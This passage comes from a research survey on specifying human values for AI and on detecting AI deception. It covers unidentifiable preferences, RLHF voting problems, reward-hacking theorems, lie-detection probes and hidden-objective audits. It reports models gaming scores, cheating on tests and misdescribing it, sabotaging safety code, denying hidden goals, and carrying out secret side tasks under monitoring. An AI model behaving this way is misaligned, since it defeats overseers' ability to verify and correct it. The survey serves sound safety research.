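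Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn about a person's preferences from behaviour alone. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. Even an observer who knew exactly how the person would act in every situation could not identify the reward function, because any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the same behaviour.

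Suppose Maria takes a heart pill every morning. Three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Score for taking the pill | Score for skipping it | How Maria chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to be well and plans perfectly | +1 | −1 | Highest score |
| She wants to be ill and always gets it wrong | −1 | +1 | Lowest score |
| She wants nothing and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | Always takes the pill |

A machine trying to help Maria would remind her about the pills under the first explanation and hide them under the second. Under the third, it would have no reason to do anything. Watching her for longer wouldn't tell it which explanation is right. If she pays extra for the pills during a shortage, the second explanation predicts that too, because the option with the lowest value of −R is always the option with the highest value of R.

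Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one in the reward function and one in the planner. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability. If the minus signs add three bits, the sensible explanation starts out only eight times as probable as the other.

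The habit explanation may even be shorter than the true one. It needs only a list of what Maria does, while a realistic one also has to separate her wishes from her forgetfulness and her optimism. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. They support it by pointing to irregularities in human bias, such as the finding that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem of telling R from −R doesn't depend on the conjecture.

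### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. People must share some of these, since they constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Assuming that people usually act sensibly for their own ends is enough to rule out the interpretation that Maria wants to be ill.

Shah and colleagues tried assumptions of this kind on simulated agents with built-in biases. One version of their program assumed that the agent was close to rational, and another was given what the agent wanted in some of the tasks. Both versions then used a neural network to learn the agent's biases. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so much less accurately than an exact method that the overall result was worse.

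Economists have dealt with a milder version of the problem for decades, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains. Suppose a person faces 10 situations with three options each. Their behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers, the probabilities of two options in each situation, but a reward function has 30, one for each option in each situation. Economists often fill the gap by assuming they already know the value of one option in each situation. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit all past behaviour perfectly but mispredict how people will respond to a change in the law.

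Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour works at a large scale under reasonable assumptions. Google fitted a model of travellers' preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But drivers mostly know which roads they like, and it is less safe to assume that people know what is good for them over a lifetime.

The assumptions may also have to be very accurate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that, under each of the three standard models of behaviour, even a tiny error about how much a person discounts the future can, in the worst case, produce a reward function at least halfway from the true one to its opposite, on their measure of distance. Real cases may be much milder. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With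 Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), they considered people who would wait an extra day for $110 instead of $100 if the choice were a month away, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Such people's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough to work out the best course of action for them.

A machine can learn more by intervening than by watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that an observer who sees only actions cannot detect certain biases. For example, if a slot machine pays out 60% of the time but a player notices only half the wins, the player acts exactly like an unbiased player at a machine that pays out 30% of the time. But an observer can detect confirmation bias by making a person's favourite option fail several times in a row, because an unbiased person gives up on it while someone who discounts bad news carries on.

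Asking people questions is a less drastic way to learn their preferences than sabotaging their choices to study them, which few people would want an assistant to do. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing which situations to ask an expert about. The method guarantees that the machine will probably learn to act approximately correctly, even if the expert makes random errors. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes robots that request new demonstrations about whatever the person seems to have neglected in the first ones. Irrationality can even help reveal preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two nearby rewards they prefer, so their route reveals nothing about the preference. An optimist takes the risk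 and heads for the larger reward, which does reveal it.

### Combining many people's preferences

Even if a machine could read each person's values perfectly, people would still disagree. For example, three people might each want a chatbot to answer a frightening medical question differently.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blunt | Gentle | Refer to a doctor |
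| Ben | Gentle | Refer to a doctor | Blunt |
| Chloe | Refer to a doctor | Blunt | Gentle |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare three possible answers from a language model, one blunt, one gentle and one a referral. Ana and Chloe prefer the blunt answer to the gentle one, Ana and Ben prefer the gentle answer to the referral, and Ben and Chloe prefer the referral to the blunt answer. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, and no reward function can represent them because the blunt answer would have to score higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under one model of random preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Real people's preferences aren't random, so cycles are probably less common in practice.

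Arrow's theorem, set out in the first section, rules out a perfect way of combining rankings. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the condition that the group must follow a unanimous preference comes from a later version of the theorem. Arrow's 1950 version instead required that the rule never move an option down because a voter moved it up, and that voters be able to produce any group ranking through their votes.

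The theorem applies to the way companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the preferred ones, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), this method ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

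Suppose three of five people rank blunt first, gentle second and referral third, while the other two rank gentle first, referral second and blunt third. With two points for each first place and one for each second, blunt gets 6 points, gentle 7 and referral 2. The chatbot learns to be gentle, although three of the five prefer blunt. Without the referral option, blunt would have won by three votes to two. The result depends on an option that nobody ranked first, which breaks Arrow's condition that the comparison of two options must not depend on any others.

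More worryingly, Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard training can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other, if the reward model can use only a fixed set of features (summarised in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). They also adapted a voting rule that avoids this, so the failure comes from the training method and not from a general theorem about voting.

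Another approach, Nash learning, trains a chatbot to give answers that people would prefer to those of a rival chatbot. Faced with Ana, Ben and Chloe, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee for people's average satisfaction, while RLHF can do arbitrarily badly if the choice of comparison pairs is skewed. Still, a patient might reasonably object to medical advice that is chosen at random.

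Asking how strongly people feel can remove the cycle. Suppose Ana gives blunt 10, gentle 9 and referral 0, Ben gives gentle 10, referral 2 and blunt 0, and Chloe gives referral 10, blunt 3 and gentle 0. The rankings are the same as before, but gentle wins with 19 points, against 13 for blunt and 12 for referral. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, since they may not be subject to its restrictions on comparing people's preferences. This seems right in principle, but Ana's 10 may not mean the same as Ben's, and people who know that their scores will shape a chatbot have a reason to exaggerate. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) points out that feedback in ordinary language can express more than a ranking but then needs interpretation.

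Someone also has to decide whose preferences count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should make this decision explicitly, with help from voting theory. The choice is political, and no theorem shows that a society cannot make it tolerably well.

### When the values themselves conflict

Eckersley was more troubled by population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of impossibility theorems in this field. The simplest one that Eckersley presents works like this, with invented numbers for how well people's lives go:

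1. Start with a million people who all have excellent lives, at level 100.
2. Raise them to 101 and add 999 million people whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1. Everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
3. Replace this unequal population with a billion people who are all at level 2. The result is equal and has more total wellbeing, so it is at least as good.
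4. Raise everyone to level 3, which is clearly better.
5. It follows that a billion people with lives barely worth living are better off as a population than a million people with excellent lives. Most people judge the opposite.

Four plausible judgements (steps 2, 3 and 4, and the common view in step 5) form a cycle, so no reward function can agree with all of them. Eckersley points out that learning values from people doesn't help, because their choices will contain the same conflict. He also argues that the problem affects existing software as well as future superintelligence, since software that allocates doctors' time already trades some people's length and quality of life against other people's.

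Eckersley's solution is to make the machine uncertain about which ranking of outcomes is right. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements. If the machine assigns probabilities to several rankings, the probabilities of violating each judgement must therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 25% or more. With n judgements in the cycle, at least one is 1/n or more. The machine may instead leave some outcomes unranked, but it must then leave at least two of the comparisons open, because if only one were open, the other three would determine it.

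Yampolskiy quotes these theorems in *On Controllability of AI*, but they are not specifically about machines. A health minister who holds all four judgements faces the same problem, yet ministers still make decisions. The theorems do rule out a specification that satisfies every common intuition, which is a good reason not to let a machine pursue any single ranking to extremes.

### Optimising a stand-in

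Even a person with perfectly consistent values would have to express them in a reward function, and whatever an engineer writes or trains will be an imperfect proxy for the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its score can never lower the true reward, and illustrate this with a robot that cleans up to three rooms.

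| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Unhackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No: the attic alone scores higher than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No: attic and bedroom score higher than the kitchen, which is worth more |

In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can vary how often it cleans each room, the proxy in the first row fails too. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, has a proxy score and a true value of 0.5. A robot that cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time has a lower proxy score, 0.4, but a higher true value, 1.4.

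The same thing happens in general. The expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the machine does each thing in each situation. If the machine can adjust those frequencies freely and the proxy's weights point in a different direction from the true ones, some small change will raise one sum and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such continuous range of behaviour, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives everything the same score. The result still holds when only nearly optimal behaviour is considered. If the machine has a finite list of behaviours to choose from, a useful imperfect proxy always exists, but a designer would need to know a good deal about the true reward to find it.

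The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that maximised the first proxy in the table would clean the attic and the bedroom every time, which gives two thirds of the possible value and harms nobody. A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

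### Limited optimisation and correction

Most practical replies limit how hard the machine optimises. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best 1% of the actions that a trusted policy might take, instead of taking the single best action it can find. Any disastrous action is then at most 100 times as likely as under the trusted policy. If that policy causes a disaster in one decision in a million, the quantilizer does so in at most one in 10,000. But it gives up most of the benefit of unusually good actions.

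*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition of reward hacking, under which hacking occurs only if optimising a reasonable proxy produces worse results than the policy the machine started with. Engineers can reduce this risk by penalising the machine for moving too far from that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy, and proves that under its assumptions the corrected proxy avoids hacking in this weaker sense. Neither result contradicts the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, because both meet a less demanding standard.

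A machine that is uncertain about its objective also has a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the owner can veto the plan and always judges correctly, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6. If the owner is wrong a fraction e of the time, this falls to 6 − 10e, so the robot should defer unless the owner is wrong more than 40% of the time.

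This argument comes from the "off-switch game" that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016. It gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident, and a robot that is confidently wrong has no reason to defer. Nayebi's design puts deference above the task, so it doesn't rely on the robot's uncertainty. Engineers would still have to specify deference correctly, but that is probably easier than specifying everything people value.

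### Written principles

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and an AI does much of the comparing of answers that people do in RLHF. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement. It also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions and gives high priority to not undermining human oversight.

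Such documents considerably weaken the claim that nobody can specify human values. A machine in 2010 could not have used the instruction "Help Maria look after her health" unless somebody had defined health. A current model can interpret it roughly as intended, because it has been trained on a vast amount of text in which people explain and criticise one another's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, since Maria might write "I want to be well" out of habit rather than because she wants it. But an engineer can supply the kind of assumption the theorem requires by telling the model to interpret her words as most people would.

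Models can follow narrow written rules fairly reliably. In early 2025 Anthropic used written rules about dangerous topics to train filters for a model's inputs and outputs. In an automated test with 10,000 attempts to get past the model's safeguards, the filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

Broad principles leave more room for interpretation. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab reported testing twelve leading models on more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as fairness against profit. The models gave substantially different answers to over 70,000 of them. AI judges agreed only moderately on whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules. Some of the vagueness in such principles is deliberate, but it means the text alone doesn't determine what a model will do.

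A model may also understand an instruction and not follow it. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no all ten times, so a clearer statement of the user's wishes would have given it no new information.

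ImpossibleBench, a test from October 2025, gives models programming tasks whose automatic checks contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks. On another set, stricter wording reduced its cheating from most attempts to about 1%. The models tested are now more than a year old, so current rates may be quite different.

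Reward gaming can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic described an experimental model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated ways, including sabotaging code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

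Engineers can now state many human values well enough for a model to understand them, so the difficulty has shifted to training and verification. Engineers still train models with scores that are only proxies for those values. A model could also comply only when it expects to be checked, which would make its aims much harder to verify.

### How much work has gone into it

Nobody seems to have counted the people working on these problems, so the person-year figures here are rough guesses that could be wrong by a factor of three. Economists have estimated preferences from choices since the 1970s, and computer scientists have worked on inverse reinforcement learning since about 2000. Most of this work assumes that people are roughly rational, so perhaps only 100 person-years have gone into the harder problem of inferring preferences when people's biases are unknown. Voting theory has more than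 75 years of research behind it, but most work applying it to training from human feedback dates from 2023 and may amount to another 100 person-years.

Published research on reward hacking may total 200 person-years. AI companies have probably done several times as much unpublished work, because customers dislike programming assistants that fake test results. These companies had money and a commercial reason to succeed, so the persistence of reward hacking through 2025 is stronger evidence of difficulty than a lack of progress on the other two problems would be. It is still weak evidence of impossibility, since stricter wording alone nearly eliminated cheating on one set of tasks.

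### Audit records

| Case | Exact claim | Support | Dedicated effort | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring values from behaviour | Behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it | A theorem for R and −R, and a conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex than the habit explanation | Perhaps 100 person-years on unknown biases, and far more on people assumed to be roughly rational | Stands without further assumptions. With them, the method works in narrow areas such as choosing routes |
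| Combining values | No rule for combining rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions, and no ranking of populations fits every common intuition | Theorems by Arrow and Arrhenius | Over 75 years of voting theory, and perhaps 100 person-years on AI feedback | Stands. Strength of preference, uncertainty or a weaker condition offers a way round |
| Proxy rewards | Over a continuous range of behaviour, no useful proxy is unhackable unless it ranks everything as the true reward does | A theorem by Skalse and colleagues, with a very strict definition | Perhaps 200 published person-years, and probably more inside companies | Stands. Limited optimisation can reduce the harm, but reward gaming still occurred in leading models in 2025 |
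| The general claim | Nobody can specify human values completely enough for a machine to act on them safely | The theorems above, and models that break instructions they understand | All of the above, and work on written principles since 2022 | True of a complete and consistent specification. Unproved for an adequate one combined with human correction |

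## Can deception by an AI be detected?

A model would be deceiving people if it knew what they wanted but complied only when it expected someone to check. Leading models already give poor accounts of their own conduct. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five of them took banned shortcuts in computer security tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. But the testers already knew about those shortcuts, while the impossibility claim concerns a model capable enough to hide what it is doing.

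A model lies when it states something it believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses this definition, which ignores motive and so covers a model that follows an instruction to give wrong answers. Strategic deception is misleading someone on purpose to reach a goal, and a model can do it with carefully chosen true statements. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues and does not reveal when asked. A model can be said to believe something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behavior.

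### Nobody has a confirmed example

Testing a deception detector requires some answers known to be deceptive and some known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack answers known to be deceptive, at least for strategic deception.

Some apparent deception involves no intent to deceive. A stick insect fools birds without planning to. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably reacting to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe anything.

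Role-play also makes it hard to test for deception. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in the style of a thriller, describing its own ramrod posture before assuring the president that all was secure. If the model was playing a part, it may not have been deceiving anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

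A prompt can also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise, so it may have been sincere when it said "I am Qwen".

These problems show up in real data. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled answers from open models. They asked each question neutrally and then under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When another AI model reviewed the cases with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes something else. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of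 what they said.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose beliefs showed in other ways. One had learned to assume that the user was female. When asked to translate into French the user's account of a trip to the bakery, it used the feminine "allée", but when asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information, which looks like a real lie. But the method is partly circular, as they acknowledge, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Such tests can include only lies that researchers can expose in at least one setting.

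Sceptics add that a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in real use, and that a model can sometimes learn to evade a detector when under pressure to do so. A good score in the laboratory may therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector works in the cases that matter most.

The shortage of examples makes it hard to test whether a detector works. A method that can detect strategic deception might already exist without anyone being able to confirm it.

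### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the best-known theoretical version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They considered a model that predicts what cameras will show, and asked how to make it report facts that the cameras miss. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that it still seems to be there. The model may have inferred this, but it might not report it.

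An AI's trainers can reward correct answers when they know the truth, but in those cases a model can earn full reward either by reporting what it knows or by reporting what a human judge would conclude. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls the first kind of model a direct translator and the second a human simulator.

| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can the trainers check? |
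|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view | No | No | Yes |
| Theft with tampered cameras | No | Yes | No |

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. In outline:

1. Trainers can base their feedback only on what they observe.
2. Suppose this feedback is correct on every training question.
3. An honest model and a model that simulates the evaluation then give the same answers in training, and get the same reward.
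4. A training method that considers only behaviour has no reason to prefer the honest one, so it may produce either.

Therefore, no such method can guarantee an honest model, even with perfect feedback. The argument resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's about Maria's heart pill, where several motives fit everything she does. A method could avoid this limit by looking inside the model as well as at its answers, or by producing honesty usually rather than with certainty. The theorem also doesn't show which kind of model is more likely to result from training. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem "currently unsolved in the worst case" and added that the bad cases may or may not come up in practice.

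Early attempts to detect deception from a model's internal activity gave encouraging results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then applied probes, small classifiers that compute a score from a network's internal activity. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. Although the models' errors may well have been reflexes rather than deliberate deception, the correct answers could still be recovered from their internal activity.

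### Apollo's probes and Liars' Bench

In early 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the result that later work usually starts from. Apollo trained a probe on statements of fact that a model completed under instructions to be honest or dishonest. It set the probe's threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary answers, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers. That is still far better than chance, but some of the deception came from role-play of the kind that Smith and colleagues question.

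Liars' Bench, released later that year, tested detectors on more kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest answers by four open models in seven datasets. Researchers usually grade detectors on such data by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

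In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. On one model, the benchmark's standard probe got a ranking score of 0.12 on this dataset, meaning it rated honest answers as more suspicious than lies 88% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues also compared six detectors, each set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None caught as many as half the lies on any of the four models.

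The models still seem to contain the information needed to detect their lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that a standard probe trained on other data averaged 0.47 across four of the datasets, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on half of a dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. So probes usually fail because they don't generalize from one kind of lie to another.

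Even the 0.93 may overstate how well the probes detect lying. In nearly every lie about hazardous questions, the model denies knowing the answer, and Al Zami and colleagues got a ranking score of 0.916 on one model just by checking for such a denial, without examining the model's internals. A detector can thus do well by responding to something that merely accompanies lying. To remove that clue, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." A probe designed to register whether the model knew the answer could distinguish the lies from the honest answers. The same approach worked on a second model and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

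Hopkins and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to judge whether an answer was a lie. The models' ranking score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. A much larger model with no special training scored 0.98 or more at identifying its own lies when asked, but some of those transcripts contained an explicit instruction to lie, which made the question easy.

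Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models that had been told to lie and on 13 models they had trained to lie. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score 50%. Apollo's type of probe fell from 85% on the instructed lies to 52% on the trained ones. A probe applied to the model's activity after it was asked "did you lie?" fell from 81% to 65%. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did best on the models trained to lie, at 82%, but the researchers had selected training examples in which that reasoning revealed what the model believed.

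### The best results of 2026

Four months later, probes did much better on some of the same models. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built a training set of 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds (*Telling FIBS*, 2026). Most of the lies contradict something stated earlier in the same conversation, so nobody has to guess what the model believes. Using another AI model to check the labels, the researchers estimated that fewer than 1% were wrong, whereas Hopkins and colleagues had to change a quarter of the labels they checked.

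They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could spot. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, the probe got a ranking score of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is strong evidence that probes don't respond only to wording.

The probe's scores varied more across all eight test models, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. Five scored between 0.90 and 0.997, two scored just over 0.8, and one scored 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only denials where the model's written reasoning supported the label, which may have left out harder cases. They also tried a much simpler method, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and measuring how strongly it leaned towards admitting that it hadn't. This did about as well, with a median score of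 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

One of the eight models had learned to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of its denials when free users asked the same question. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users. If so, an auditor who asked in that setting would get a sincere but misleading denial.

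*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a related problem for lie detection, a model that sincerely believes its harmful conduct is helpful. Because such a model says what it believes, even a perfect lie detector would miss its dangerous aims.

Probes may be more immediately useful for monitoring AI agents at work. FAR.AI tested them on agents instructed to carry out a secret side task along with their official one. The best probe got a ranking score of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions, and was far cheaper to run. FAR.AI recommends such probes for any risky deployment, but says false alarms may be a problem in real use.

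### Auditing for a hidden objective

An auditor can discover a model's hidden objective without catching the model in a particular lie. In March 2025 Anthropic reported a blind exercise with a model it had trained to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and they found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and did not find it. A developer auditing its own model would have access to the weights and training data, but a foreign inspector probably wouldn't.

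*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the investigated model to continue. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less.

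Ten guesses is a generous allowance, and success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the target. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now more than a year old. Different tools also found different things. Ordinary conversation exposed a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With summaries of automated interviews added, the figures were 37 and 41. Pooling guesses from several tools used separately might therefore find more than any one tool.

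### One deceptive answer in a thousand

Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and a test catches 95% of the deceptive answers but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones. Even with a test this accurate, only about one in twelve flagged answers is deceptive.

Measured detectors do worse, even when they have a high ranking score. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports by AI agents. The probe had a ranking score of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the cases at a false positive rate of 1%, and 56.8% at 2%. The table shows what would happen if published rates held for the 100,000 answers.

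| Detector | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Apollo's probe, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, lower false positive rate | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| *AgentDecept*, higher false positive rate | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |

Alarms can still be useful at these rates, although punishing or shutting down a model at every one would be absurd. In the first example, the test reduces the number of answers that need a closer look from 100,000 to 1,094. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 90 hours instead of more than 8,000. If a second test were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag 90 of the deceptive answers and about ten honest ones, so nine alarms in ten would be real. Independence is hard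 to get, though, because two probes that read the same internal activity may both wrongly flag the same honest answers.

The total number of alarms can also help detect deception. An entirely honest model would trigger about 1,000, give or take roughly 30, so 1,094 would suggest that something was wrong. But this works only if someone has measured the false positive rate very precisely. If the rate were really 1.1% rather than 1%, an honest model would trigger about 1,100.

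### The polygraph

Polygraph screening has the same problem. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily processes while someone answers questions. In 2002 the National Research Council reviewed the evidence and found that polygraphs can separate lies from truth "at rates well above chance" when the questions are about a specific event, such as a crime. But it found them too inaccurate to screen employees for spies, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). The review's example has the same proportions as the one above, with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees.

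The US Department of Energy ended general polygraph screening in October 2006. The number of employees covered fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a Congressional Research Service report (Cumming, 2007). The department evidently still considered the test useful for some purposes, despite its unreliability.

Two of the polygraph's weaknesses closely match those of AI lie detectors. First, no bodily sign is unique to lying, and an innocent person may react strongly to an accusing question (Center for Inquiry, 2005). Second, much of the research used mock crimes. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the consequences in those studies almost never matched the seriousness of real ones. Tests in which a model plays a dishonest agent have the same weakness.

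The comparison fails in other respects, mostly to the advantage of people studying AI. Researchers can run a thousand copies of a model and question each one separately, which is impossible with a human suspect. They can ask the same question with and without giving the model a reason to lie, and restart it from the same point so that it doesn't remember the earlier interview. They can read all its internal activity, whereas a polygraph picks up only a few bodily side effects. They can also build a second model that differs only in one hidden goal, as FAR.AI's experiment required.

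In one way, deception is harder to detect in a model than in a spy. A model's beliefs may change with the prompt, and nobody is sure which motives to attribute to it, whereas a spy has fairly stable beliefs and recognisably human motives. Investigators also eventually catch some spies and learn what they were hiding.

### No certain detector, or no useful one

Some researchers hoped that interpretability would provide certainty, because a model's computations should be much harder to fake than its statements. Neel Nanda once shared this hope, but in his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that people who hold it judge interpretability by a lower standard than other methods. His best reason is that it is hard to prove a negative, since someone who has explained 99% of a model and found no deception still can't rule it out in the remaining 1%.

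One commenter replied that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part and leave out the rest. This is sensible in principle, but another commenter doubted that any explanation so far had covered more than 20 to 50% of even the small parts it tried to explain. Nanda also qualifies his own claim by saying he can't predict what thousands of years' worth of research by AI systems might achieve, a caveat that matters more now than when he wrote it.

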